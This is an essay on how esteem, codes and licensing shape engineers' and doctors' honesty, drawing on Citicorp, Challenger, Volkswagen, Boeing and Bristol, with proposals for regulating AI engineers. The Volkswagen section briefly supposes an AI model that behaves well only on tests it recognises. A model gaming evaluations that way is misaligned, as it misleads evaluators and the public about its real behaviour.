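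A Royal Commission blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and the designer, Peter Szlapka. It ruled out neglect of duty and ignorance of common professional knowledge, according to the findings quoted in STRUCTURE magazine's *Quebec Bridge Part 2*. Some historians consider that verdict too narrow. Cooper was one of the most admired bridge engineers in North America, and when officials proposed that someone else check his specifications, he objected that this would make him a subordinate. Esteem can let a bad decision stand if it makes an expert too proud to accept a second opinion and others too deferential to insist on one.

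In 1922 Herbert Haultain, a mining engineer at the University of Toronto, called for a ceremony to bind Canadian engineers to their duties. Rudyard Kipling wrote one, and the first engineers went through it in 1925, according to the Corporation of the Seven Wardens' *A Brief History of the Calling of An Engineer*. The Generalist Academy's *The engineer's ring* (2019) quotes the older wording, in which new engineers stand before "my betters and my equals in my Calling" and promise not to let bad workmanship pass. They then receive an iron ring to wear on the little finger of their working hand. Engineers Geoscientists Manitoba's *Iron Ring Ceremony* dismisses as a myth the popular story that the first rings came from the wreckage of the Quebec Bridge.

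The ceremony gives engineers a group of peers to compare themselves with and a standard to meet in front of those peers. But it doesn't help anyone find out who has broken the promise, and the ring is not a licence to practise.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, describes protecting the public as the "overriding value" in its code. If an engineer's judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life, the code requires the engineer to notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority, which may mean going over a manager's head.

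A state board can revoke an engineer's licence for misconduct, but most engineers in American industry don't need one. Maryland's statute, as PocketLaw reproduces it, lets employees of a manufacturing corporation practise engineering without a licence if their work relates to the corporation's products. NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions* reports exemptions of varying breadth in 53 states and territories. NSPE wants to abolish them but concedes that a licence doesn't guarantee safety. The mechanical engineers' society, ASME (2014), defended the exemption, partly because engineers who work in several states face different rules in each. Some people have proposed licensing AI developers.

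The exemption leaves a gap where engineers face the most pressure from an employer. Engineers who design rockets or aeroplanes may have no licence to lose and no client besides their employer, whereas those who design office towers usually have a licence and several clients.

### Citicorp Center: an engineer reports his own mistake

William LeMessurier had a lot of esteem to lose in 1978. He had just been elected to the National Academy of Engineering, and people admired the steel frame he had designed for Citicorp's new 59-storey tower in Manhattan, which stands on columns at the middle of its sides instead of at the corners. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) describes how a student's question led LeMessurier to calculate the effect of wind striking the tower diagonally. He found that it would increase the load on some of the braces by 40 percent.

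LeMessurier had also learned that the builders had bolted the braces together instead of welding them. The wind pulls each joint apart and the building's weight presses it together, so the bolts carry only the difference. Suppose the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with a force of 75. The bolts carry 100 − 75 = 25. If the pull rises by 40 percent, they carry 140 − 75 = 65, or 160 percent more, which is the increase he calculated. He concluded that a storm as strong as New York could expect every 16 years might bring the tower down. A 410-ton block at the top steadied the building and made this less likely, but it needed electricity.

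Besides LeMessurier, only a Canadian wind expert knew the full implications, and LeMessurier was sure he would keep quiet. LeMessurier considered staying silent and, briefly, suicide. He expected lawsuits, bankruptcy and disgrace if he spoke. Within two weeks he had told his insurer's lawyers, the architect, Citicorp and the city, and welders were working through the night to strengthen the joints.

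City officials praised LeMessurier's candour. Arthur Nusbaum, who managed the construction work, explained why: "If you're gonna kill a guy like LeMessurier, why should anybody ever talk?" Citicorp accepted $2 million from LeMessurier's insurer and never sued him, and his reputation improved.

In LeMessurier's case, conditions were unusually good for esteem to encourage honesty. He could not leave the decision to a committee, because nobody else was going to raise the problem. Engineers all agree that buildings should not collapse. The people he told included experts who understood the risk he took by admitting the problem, and he could propose a repair when he disclosed it. But Leslie Robertson, the engineer who advised on the repairs, doubted that every engineer would have done the same.

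Citicorp told the public that its engineers had found "no danger", and LeMessurier supplied a cover story about new wind data. A newspaper strike then spared him an interview with the New York Times. Officials secretly planned to evacuate the neighbourhood, and on September 1 a hurricane headed towards the city before turning out to sea. The public learned about all this in 1995.

Kremer, in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, objects that LeMessurier also kept the lesson from other engineers. In April 1995 LeMessurier presented a paper on his career in wind engineering that discussed the tower at length but left out the crisis. In a very similar case, NSPE's ethics board ruled that reporting the flaw promptly was commendable, but that fear of panic did not justify hiding the danger from thousands of people. The wish for esteem could explain both LeMessurier's confession and his silence, since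 he told people likely to admire him for it and hid the mistake from people who might not. He said he wanted to avoid terrifying the public, which may also be true.

Parts of the story are disputed. LeMessurier said he learned about the bolts only after the tower was finished, but a managing principal at his firm told Kremer that the two had discussed the change beforehand. The student, Diane Hartley, never spoke to LeMessurier himself, according to 99% Invisible's *Structural Integrity*. In NIST's *Blown Away*, the engineer Dat Duthinh reports modern calculations suggesting that diagonal winds were no more dangerous to the tower than head-on ones, so the repairs may have been unnecessary. The calculations used wind-tunnel data from a similar building, and Engineers Ireland's *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* notes that they leave out neighbouring buildings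 and the tower's exact shape. Even if the repairs were unnecessary, LeMessurier believed the tower could fall when he decided to speak.

### Challenger: objections that never reached the top

The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no power to stop it. They worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the rockets' segments, and on earlier flights hot gas had leaked past some of them. The leakage was especially bad on the coldest of those flights, when the rings were at 53°F. On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F for the launch the next morning.

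In a telephone conference with NASA that evening, Thiokol's engineers argued for a delay, and the company at first recommended not launching below 53°F. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, responded that he was "appalled", though he added that he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, testified that the criticism made him wonder what he had missed.

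Thiokol then left the call to confer in private. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, walked up to the managers with photographs and a sketch, but stopped when they saw that the managers were not persuaded. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund joined the other managers in approving the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

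Lund belonged to two reference groups, and Mason's remark made clear which one counted that night. Lund may have dreaded looking foolish to NASA's engineers, but Thiokol also had ordinary business reasons to please NASA. Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) reports that Thiokol's $800 million contract was up for renewal and that the company faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters caused a delay. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position "to accommodate a major customer".

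People on the call also disagreed about what a responsible engineer should do with incomplete data. Contractors normally had to show that a rocket was ready to fly. That night, Lund said, Thiokol was trying to prove that the rocket would fail, which nobody could do. NASA had some grounds for its position, because one earlier leak had happened at 75°F.

The most damaging failure was that too few people at NASA knew of the engineers' objections. When Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching, a NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Brian Russell, one of the Thiokol engineers, still regrets not telling NASA that there was "a dissenting view". Four top NASA officials testified that they had not known about the objections. One of them, the launch director, said he would not have launched if he had. Boisjoly had argued hard, but he accepted that managers were entitled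 to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. On that view, an engineer can fully do his duty without anyone outside the company hearing of the danger.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, continued to argue for a delay. He told NASA officials that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. Thinking about how others would later judge him may have strengthened his resolve, but the warning had no apparent effect on the officials.

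AI labs could easily repeat this mistake. If a lab's board sees only the release committee's final recommendation, it won't know if half the safety team objected. The lab could require the committee to attach signed objections to every recommendation, so that no manager has to decide whether to pass them on.

### What became of the Challenger engineers

The commission learned about the engineers' objections from McDonald, not from NASA. When a NASA official passed over them at a closed hearing, McDonald stood up at the back of the room to correct the record. Michigan Public's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021) reports that Thiokol demoted him. The company relented after a congressman introduced a resolution threatening its NASA contracts. McDonald later said that the commission and Congress had saved his job, according to the Portland Press Herald.

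Accounts differ on how fully McDonald's career recovered. Michigan Public reports that Thiokol made him a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly writes that McDonald only got his old job back and did not lead the redesign, while some people who had kept quiet were promoted. Boisjoly wrote this before 1989, so McDonald's promotion may have come later.

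Boisjoly gave the commission his internal memos, including one written six months before the launch that warned of a catastrophe. A company president scolded him for airing dirty laundry and secretly ordered that he have no contact with NASA. Some colleagues thought his testimony was hurting the company they all depended on. By July 1986 he could no longer face going to work. UMass Lowell's *Roger Boisjoly ’60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger to the Space Shuttle* quotes him as saying that the astronaut Sally Ride, who hugged him after he testified, was the only person to make a gesture of support.

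Boisjoly later gave more than 300 talks on ethics and received several honours. But the wider profession's admiration came late and mostly from strangers, while his colleagues were hostile immediately and he faced that hostility every day. Congress could use Thiokol's contracts to get McDonald's job back, but it couldn't make Boisjoly's colleagues accept him.

Staying silent or being overruled could also do harm. Bob Ebeling, who had raised the alarm that afternoon, felt guilty for 30 years because he thought he should have done more. NASA changed its procedures so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team. Yet after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators again found barriers that had "stifled professional differences of opinion".

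### Volkswagen: praise for the wrong measurement

In 2006 engineers at Volkswagen realised that they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet American limits on nitrogen oxides and appeal to customers. They wrote software that detected official tests, ran the emissions controls fully during them, and weakened the controls on the road.

The statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017 shows that some engineers knew it was wrong to cheat on emissions tests. They objected in the autumn of 2006, with their supervisors' support, and took the matter to a more senior manager, who told them to go ahead and not to get caught. The objectors seem to have had their immediate colleagues' respect, but the manager who made the decision wanted the car on sale, and none of the objectors told the regulators.

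Outsiders rewarded the fraud with esteem. An American car magazine named the diesel Jetta its Green Car of the Year for 2009, and gave the award to a diesel Audi from the same group a year later. The judges could see official test results and fuel economy, but had no measurements of emissions on ordinary roads. The awards did nothing to make the cars cleaner, and they made it harder to confess because the company now had a green image to lose.

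The fraud began to emerge when researchers at West Virginia University tested a few cars on the road with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit. The company gave regulators false explanations for more than a year, until an employee disobeyed his instructions in August 2015 and told California officials about the software. Volkswagen later paid $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, and several employees went to prison.

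Esteem failed here because observers could not see the conduct they meant to admire. An AI lab could win similar praise for a model that behaves well only on tests it recognises. A prize or scorecard that rewards test results therefore needs somebody to measure behaviour in ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did.

### Boeing: contempt that stayed private

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Different people at Boeing had known about parts of the danger. According to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the software was vulnerable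 to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design even though it had this vulnerability.

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch to the 737 MAX without expensive training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions. An engineer who drew attention to MCAS therefore put at risk both the schedule and one of the aircraft's selling points.

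The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf. Their role resembles that of a professional inside the company who answers to a higher standard, but Boeing still paid them and decided their promotions. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The House committee found several cases in which these authorised employees had failed to act in the FAA's interest.

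Disesteem was common inside Boeing. In messages that later became public, employees mocked the aircraft as the work of clowns and said they wouldn't let their families fly on it. But they shared their contempt with friends, so it could not embarrass the managers in charge. Even blunt criticism sent to a manager could fail. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 that exhausted workers were making mistakes and that production should stop. Boeing kept the line running. Pierson retired that summer and went public after the crashes. Boeing denied that the factory's problems had caused them, and the official investigations focused on MCAS, the sensors, maintenance and the pilots' response.

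Pierson did much of what a professional code would require, but he depended on the opinion of a manager who was trying to deliver aircraft on time. If a respected outsider had also received his letter, the manager would have found it more embarrassing to ignore.

### Fission: the race for credit

The engineers at Thiokol and Boeing risked their colleagues' disapproval by asking for delay, and physicists in 1939 risked losing credit for one of the century's great discoveries.

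In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, they might split further nuclei in a chain reaction that could perhaps power a bomb. On February 2, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. He warned of bombs in the hands of "certain governments" and raised the idea of withholding results.

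Joliot did not reply. He and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski found the extra neutrons, and on March 8 Kowarski took their paper to the airport to get it to *Nature* sooner. *Nature* published it ten days later. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had made the same discovery in New York and asked an American journal to hold their papers. At the end of March, Szilard's allies cabled Paris to propose that journals record the date of each paper but delay printing it. The French group answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because American newspapers already knew of related work.

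In April the group published an estimate that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. The figure was too high, but it suggested that a chain reaction was possible. Two days later the German chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to their war ministry about a new kind of explosive. By then the Americans had given up waiting and published too.

Joliot had reason to fear losing credit. In 1932 he and Irène Joliot-Curie had published an experiment whose meaning they missed. James Chadwick saw that it pointed to a new particle, the neutron, and won a Nobel Prize. But Joliot also believed in open science, and one letter from Szilard gave him little reason to think that everyone else would keep quiet. Fermi disliked secrecy as well. Each group expected that if it stayed silent, another would publish and get the credit, much like firms that race because other firms are racing. Physicists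 admired whoever published first, and nobody outside a small circle would have known who had waited.

Secrecy worked better once war began. In October 1939 the French group deposited a sealed account of its ideas on chain reactions with the Academy of Sciences in Paris, which protected its claim to the ideas without revealing them. In June 1940 two American physicists published the discovery of neptunium, an element that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons, and British scientists protested. The physicist Gregory Breit then organised a committee, and American journals sent it sensitive papers. Authors who agreed to a delay could keep their original submission date, and many of the papers appeared after the war.

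The committee made it easier for authors to hold back their work by preserving their credit for it, and it gave them an audience that knew what they had withheld. The war changed much else, including physicists' loyalties and who paid for their work, so it is impossible to say how much the dates mattered.

Withholding results may have slowed Germany's nuclear research. Fermi's group did not publish its finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it useful in a reactor. German physicists, misled by their own measurement of graphite, relied on scarce heavy water instead. But the lack of publications also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov. In 1942 he noticed that well-known Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

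An AI lab could copy the sealed deposit. A researcher who found a dangerous technique would file a dated description with an outside body and could claim the discovery later. This would work poorly if rivals kept publishing, or if researchers needed public papers soon to get their next job.

### The cases nobody investigates

Famous cases are a biased sample, because investigators write long reports about disasters and ethics teachers look for heroes. An engineer who persuades her manager to fix a valve leaves at most a memo.

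Accident reports can mislead readers about how often objecting works. Suppose engineers object to 100 risky decisions and managers listen 90 times. In one of the other ten cases, people die. The public will read a thorough report on a company that ignored its engineers, and may conclude that objecting is useless, although it worked nine times out of ten.

The bias can also favour cases in which engineers spoke up. Citicorp became a lesson in professional courage only because Morgenstern heard about it at a dinner party and LeMessurier agreed to talk. An engineer who had kept quiet about a flaw would have had every reason to stay silent. Kremer reports that LeMessurier told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he knew of another tower, about 50 storeys high, that was likely to collapse. He declined to name it and said there were "a lot of them out there".

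Hindsight distorts these stories too. Readers know that Challenger exploded, so the engineers' warnings look obviously right and the managers' doubts look like cowardice. People seldom tell stories about an engineer who delayed a project for a month over a danger that turned out not to exist. Her colleagues may have thought less of her for it, and their reaction probably affected whether she spoke up next time.

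A fairer study would begin with a company's complete file of objections and follow each one, whatever came of it. AI labs could start keeping such files now, recording who objected, what evidence they had, who decided, and what happened to the objector's career over the next few years. Outside researchers could then compare people who raised concerns, including those whose concerns proved mistaken, with similar colleagues who didn't.

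## Medicine: self-regulation, its failures, and proposals to copy it for AI

Doctors need a licence to treat patients, whereas an engineer can design rockets for a whole career without one. The Hippocratic oath is the best-known part of medicine's system for keeping doctors honest, and it is probably the weakest. In the experiments on codes and oaths, reading a code of ethics had no detectable effect on software developers, and the oaths that worked were taken moments before the temptation. Medicine backs its oath with long training, licences, disciplinary boards, lawsuits and the doctor's duty to the patient.

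Much of medicine's self-regulation is less than two centuries old. Sharma writes in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that in the mid-1800s perhaps half of Harvard's medical students couldn't write, and that even educated surgeons dropped instruments and kept using them without sterilising them again. Patients responded with a wave of lawsuits. To win back the public's trust, doctors campaigned for compulsory licences, and medical schools lengthened their courses and set harder entrance exams.

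Other doctors judge a doctor for years before she starts her first permanent job, so they are already her reference group when she joins an employer. Licensing gives that group power over her, because losing her licence would bar her from every job she trained for, not just her current one. If she harms a patient, a court judges her against what competent doctors ordinarily do, and other doctors testify about what that is. Her patients have also met her and can complain about her by name. AI developers have no close equivalent, because the victims of a catastrophe could be people who had never used the model.

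Long training can teach the wrong lessons too. *The opioid‐impaired provider* describes a "hidden curriculum", in which students hear about their duties in lectures and then copy the attitudes of the senior doctors they work for. If those doctors never report a colleague, the students learn not to report either.

### Doctors who knew and kept quiet

Boards can rarely discipline a doctor they haven't heard about, so they depend heavily on other doctors to report dangerous colleagues. Eric Campbell and colleagues published a survey of 1,662 American doctors in 2007. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *In the Literature*, 96 percent agreed that doctors should report impaired or incompetent colleagues. Of those who had known of such a colleague in the previous three years, 45 percent had at least once failed to make a report.

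The same doctors did much better on honesty towards patients, with fewer than 1 percent saying they had told a patient something untrue. The gap between what doctors believed and what they did was widest on the duty to police one another. Campbell told Psychiatry Online that people may overstate their good attitudes and understate their bad behaviour, so the real gap may be wider.

For *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (2010), DesRoches, Rao and colleagues surveyed 1,891 doctors in seven specialties, 64 percent of those eligible. Of these doctors, 64 percent "completely" agreed with the duty to report impaired or incompetent colleagues. The earlier survey's higher figure also included people who agreed somewhat, so the difference doesn't mean that support had collapsed. Of the 309 doctors with direct knowledge of such a colleague, 67 percent had reported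 the most recent one.

The researchers asked all 309 whether, at any time in the past three years, they had stayed silent for one of these reasons:

| Reason for not reporting | Share of the 309 |
|---|---|
| Someone else was taking care of it | 19% |
| Nothing would happen as a result | 15% |
| Fear of retribution | 12% |
| It was not their responsibility | 10% |
| The colleague would suffer excessive punishment | 9% |
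| They did not know how to report | 8% |
| It could easily happen to them | 8% |

Doctors may find it easier to admit to a mistaken assumption than to admit to fear. But if their answers are roughly accurate, protecting whistleblowers solves only part of the problem. DesRoches and colleagues also recommend confidentially telling the person who made a report what came of it. An AI lab could easily do this, and it could name one person who must act on each report, so that nobody can assume someone else is handling it.

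About three-quarters of doctors in hospitals and medical schools had reported the colleague, compared with 44 percent of those in practices of one or two doctors. The researchers suggest that doctors in small practices may not know the procedure, or may fear losing the referrals they depend on. Graduates of foreign medical schools were also less likely to report than graduates of American ones (45 against 73 percent), perhaps because they felt less secure in their positions. AI researchers whose visas depend on their employer have a similar reason to keep quiet.

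The threat of lawsuits seems to have made little difference to whether doctors reported colleagues. DesRoches and colleagues divided the states into three groups by the number of malpractice claims paid per doctor, and the shares of doctors who reported a colleague in those groups were 67, 64 and 66 percent. This is a crude measure, and liability may make doctors more careful in their own work even if it doesn't make them report others.

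Matthew Wynia of the American Medical Association (AMA) wrote in an editorial that "individual physicians cannot always be relied on" to report dangerous colleagues, according to Scientific American's *Many physicians fail to report incompetent or incapacitated colleagues*. The editorial, quoted at more length in Newswise's *Most physicians support reporting impaired incompetent colleagues*, also defends self-regulation as a web of checks, of which reporting is only one. That defence is fair, and the doctors' two-thirds reporting rate is respectable compared with Volkswagen, where none of the engineers who objected to the cheating software told a regulator. But the doctors' rate is self-reported, and some of the colleagues they thought incompetent may only have disagreed with them about a treatment.

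Doctors can also abuse a duty to report. In *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting*, a survey of about 120 doctors, one wrote that a department head used the process against enemies, and another that nobody ever reported the doctors who brought in the most money. The survey was small and may have attracted doctors with a grievance, but a lab would still need to watch for the same pattern with its star researchers.

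### Bristol: figures that nobody had to answer for

Surveys of doctors who kept quiet can't show what happened to the patients. A public inquiry spent almost three years investigating children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England. The BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* (2001) found that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery at Bristol than would have died at a typical English unit. The death rate was probably double the national one.

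The doctors at Bristol recorded operations and deaths, circulated reports and met regularly to discuss the figures. Some explained the deaths by saying that their patients were sicker than other hospitals' patients, but the inquiry's experts ruled this out. Many trusted that results would improve with practice. No one outside the unit made them defend these beliefs. The Royal College of Surgeons thought that the hospital or a government advisory group was checking the quality of care, and the advisory group thought that the Royal College or the health authorities were. Both national bodies assumed that someone else was dealing with the problem, which was also the most common excuse in the American survey.

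The inquiry described a "club culture" in which a few people had too much control. Those who tried to raise concerns struggled to get a hearing. One of them was Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who noticed the deaths soon after he arrived in 1988 and later took a job in Australia. The inquiry called the doctors dedicated and well-motivated, and did not accuse them of knowingly protecting bad surgeons. It blamed the organisation of British hospitals as much as any individual. But people seem to have decided whose account to believe by that person's standing among colleagues, accepting a senior surgeon's explanation that the cases were difficult over a newcomer's figures.

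In January 1995 a child named Joshua Loveday died during surgery, and the hospital finally brought in outside reviewers. According to the BRI Inquiry, in 1998 the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, found two surgeons and the hospital trust's chief executive guilty of serious professional misconduct. The council struck off the chief executive and one of the surgeons, and barred the other from operating on children for three years. By then the unit had been under new arrangements for some time, so the punishment could only deter others.

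The council could punish the chief executive because he was a registered doctor. A scheme that licensed only AI engineers could not punish a chief executive who had never been one, even if he had ordered a reckless release. Licensing schemes can also leave out organisations. According to the Health Foundation, the British government accepted most of the inquiry's recommendations but rejected one that would have required whole hospital trusts, not just doctors, to prove periodically that they were fit to provide care.

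### The psychologists and the Pentagon

Professional bodies failed to look for problems at Bristol, whereas the American Psychological Association (APA) was too eager for a powerful employer's approval.

After the attacks of September 2001, psychologists advised American military interrogators at Guantánamo Bay and elsewhere. In 2005, as the press reported abuse, the American Psychological Association (APA) set up a task force to decide whether this was ethical. Most of its voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies. It concluded that psychologists could take part.

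The APA later hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate. His 2015 report concluded that APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the association's guidelines loose and no more restrictive than the department's own rules. He found that the APA's main motive was to win favour with the department, which employed many psychologists and paid for research. He also concluded that the APA's ethics office had mishandled complaints to protect prominent military psychologists. He found no evidence that APA officials knew of the abusive interrogation programme, but thought they had strong reasons to suspect abuse and avoided finding out. Several people he criticised denied any collusion and sued for defamation.

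Sharma cites the AMA's ban on helping with torture as an example of what a profession can refuse to do. In 2006 the AMA and the American Psychiatric Association told their members not to take part directly in interrogations. The Pentagon then said it would rely on psychologists instead, so the refusal moved the work to another profession.

Public disgrace eventually changed the APA's policy. Within weeks of the Hoffman report, the APA's governing council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. Some members had been demanding this for nearly a decade. A society of AI engineers would face a similar temptation to accommodate employers if most of its members worked for a few labs that also paid for its conferences.

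### Reich: a field without outcasts

The Stanford philosopher Rob Reich thinks AI lacks even the informal norms that usually come before licences and boards. In a Stanford HAI interview (*Rob Reich*, 2022), he compared AI science to "a late-stage teenager", newly powerful and not yet able to judge risks. Computer science is only a few decades old, and its graduates didn't gain real social power until the 2000s.

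Reich's main comparison is with CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, had a nightmare about what Hitler might have done with it, and helped bring together biologists, who adopted a moratorium on using CRISPR to alter human eggs, sperm or embryos. When a researcher in China later edited embryos anyway, scientists shunned him, conferences withdrew their invitations and no journal would publish his work. Reich then asks whether anyone can name an AI scientist whose model led to the same treatment. He thinks a person who built a system to predict criminality from faces would lose no professional opportunities.

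This is a good test of whether a field has norms, but the example also shows their limits. The moratorium didn't stop the researcher, and the Chinese government sent him to prison, a much harsher penalty than losing his peers' esteem. Biologists also need journals and conferences to make a career, whereas an AI researcher can succeed at a frontier lab without publishing anything. Exclusion from conferences would therefore hurt her less than losing her manager's confidence.

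Reich wants famous AI scientists to speak up for a code of conduct, but he also wants outside auditors and something like the review boards that must approve medical research on people. He gives little weight to companies' own codes, because they don't affect what happens elsewhere. Stanford has tried one of his ideas, requiring researchers who seek certain AI grants to pass an ethics review. The timing helps because nobody has yet spent months on the project. A lab could similarly require a review before giving a team the computing power for a large training run. Reich warns against copying medicine's norms wholesale. Bristol is also a reason to be careful about relying on famous scientists, because prominent people sometimes need checking more than anyone else.

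### Sharma: licences for AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes a full system of professional regulation for AI engineers. Nobody could build commercial AI products in the United States without a licence. To get one, an engineer would have to complete approved training, including courses on safety and ethics, and prove her competence. A federal board would define which jobs count as AI engineering and could revise that definition as the technology changed. The board would also work with professional associations to write detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for this is the psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, one edition of which took thousands of experts six years to produce.

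Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a tribunal, which could fine her, suspend her or take away her licence. People harmed by her work could also sue her for malpractice, even if they had never been her customers. Employers would probably pay for her insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give them their own reason not to put her in a risky position.

Sharma also wants one person to answer for each product. In 1981 two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer argued that a colleague was responsible for the fatal change, but a professional committee ruled that the engineer whose seal approved the final design was responsible for the whole design. Under Sharma's scheme, an AI engineer who gave a model final approval could likewise be responsible for everything from its training data to its safety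 tests, including work done by others.

The most attractive part of the proposal is that an employer couldn't make engineers break their profession's rules. Sharma calls this protection a shield. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients a day if that would force her to commit malpractice. Similarly, if the profession banned the open release of very capable models, Meta couldn't force its engineers to release one. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, an earlier and shorter version of the argument, Sharma (2023) says that a licensed engineer would hold "the trump card" on development decisions.

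The shield could work because it removes the advantage of replacing someone who refuses. Suppose a manager wants to release a model without a planned test. Today, an engineer who refuses to approve the release loses the manager's goodwill, and the manager asks someone else. With licences, everyone entitled to approve it faces the same rule, so the manager gains little by asking another engineer. The engineer can also refuse without accusing the manager of anything, by saying that she would lose her licence.

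But managers will fear the rule only if the board enforces it. Suppose that losing her licence would cost an engineer $5 million in future earnings, and the board catches one violation in fifty. Her expected loss from breaking the rule is

0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000,

and a frontier lab could easily offer a bigger bonus than that. Shame would add to the cost, provided her colleagues thought the violation shameful. Sharma admits that medical boards punish too little, partly because they have too few staff and too little money. She would fund the AI board properly, open its proceedings to the public and perhaps let a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce its standards.

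Another gap is that Sharma would not require licences for work in research labs or open-source communities, because it isn't for sale to the public. On this view, such work is like studying a new treatment in a laboratory, which isn't practising medicine. At a frontier lab, this exemption could cover models that the company trains and uses only internally, some of which may be more dangerous than anything it sells.

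### Is there a standard to enforce?

The law professor Bryan Choi has argued for treating software developers as professionals in malpractice cases, but he doubts that this suits AI engineers. He thinks AI engineering is too young a field and that its members don't agree on what good practice is.

Sharma replies that no profession began with complete standards. Doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, and a court can accept that competent experts disagree. A profession can start by forbidding the worst practices, and the threat of lawsuits gives its members a reason to write the remaining standards. She cites the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out to help hospitals with Covid-19. One review of 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course found none fit for clinical use, mostly because of basic errors.

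That is a strong argument for licensing people who build medical software, but a weaker one for licensing engineers at frontier labs, who seldom lack basic skills. These engineers have no reliable way to tell whether a very capable model is safe, and a licensing exam can't test knowledge that nobody has. A minimum standard would still be worth having at these labs for conduct that doesn't depend on such knowledge, such as keeping honest records of failed tests.

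Malpractice law could even protect bad habits. A jury in an ordinary negligence case may decide that a whole industry is careless, while the court in a malpractice case largely defers to the profession's customs. Sharma presents this deference as a benefit to engineers, because it would protect them from juries that don't understand AI. But if every lab tests its models too little, an engineer who does the same is following custom and has a good defence. The rule works best when the profession's standards are already higher than its employers would like.

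The workforce is also international. Sharma wants a federal licence because AI crosses state boundaries easily, but it crosses national boundaries almost as easily. A doctor has to be near her patient for most treatment, so the country where the patient lives can control who provides it. A lab can train a model in one country and sell access to it in many others. The United States could require a licensed engineer to approve any model sold there, wherever its developers lived, but this would not cover a model that a foreign lab never tried to sell in America. Informal disesteem may cross borders more easily than a licence. Scientists in many countries shunned the researcher who edited embryos, although no treaty required them to.

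### Who would control the board?

Licensed occupations often keep other people out. American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, a gap that is hard to explain by risk to the public. Critics of medical boards accuse them of preserving a shortage of doctors. An AI board could similarly shield the biggest labs from competitors by requiring procedures that only those labs could afford.

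Sharma answers that licensing individuals is less dangerous in this respect than licensing companies or models. An engineer who left a large company could keep her licence and use it to reassure investors in her own company. Sharma would also split the board equally between members of the practising profession and outsiders.

These are sensible precautions, but a licensed engineer would still need access to a data centre to train a frontier model. Sharma herself describes the cost of training as a high barrier to new companies, so an engineer who left a frontier lab would probably join another or build something smaller. The outside members would also need enough technical knowledge to challenge the practitioners, and many people with that knowledge work for the labs, used to work for them or hope to.

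### The engineers' case of 1978

A professional society can break antitrust law with a rule it defends on safety grounds, even if it has no licensing powers. The US National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that engineers who won work with very low bids would be tempted to do it badly, endangering the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled the ban illegal. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, quotes the court's description of the safety argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American law against restraining competition.

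O'Keefe notes that the engineers' argument closely resembles the case against an AI race. If AI engineers agreed to stop work for six months because racing was dangerous, they would be justifying the agreement with the same reason the court had rejected.

A narrower rule, in which a professional body forbids its members to build unsafe AI, has better prospects. O'Keefe argues that a court might weigh such a rule's good and bad effects on competition instead of condemning it automatically. To qualify for this review, the rule could not directly limit prices or output, and it would have to correct a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge what they are buying. The Supreme Court allowed this kind of review in 1999 for a dental association's limits on advertising.

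However, the benefits have to go to customers, so protecting everyone else from a catastrophe doesn't count. The engineers would have to argue that their rule helped businesses that can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, which may be true but isn't the main reason for wanting the rule.

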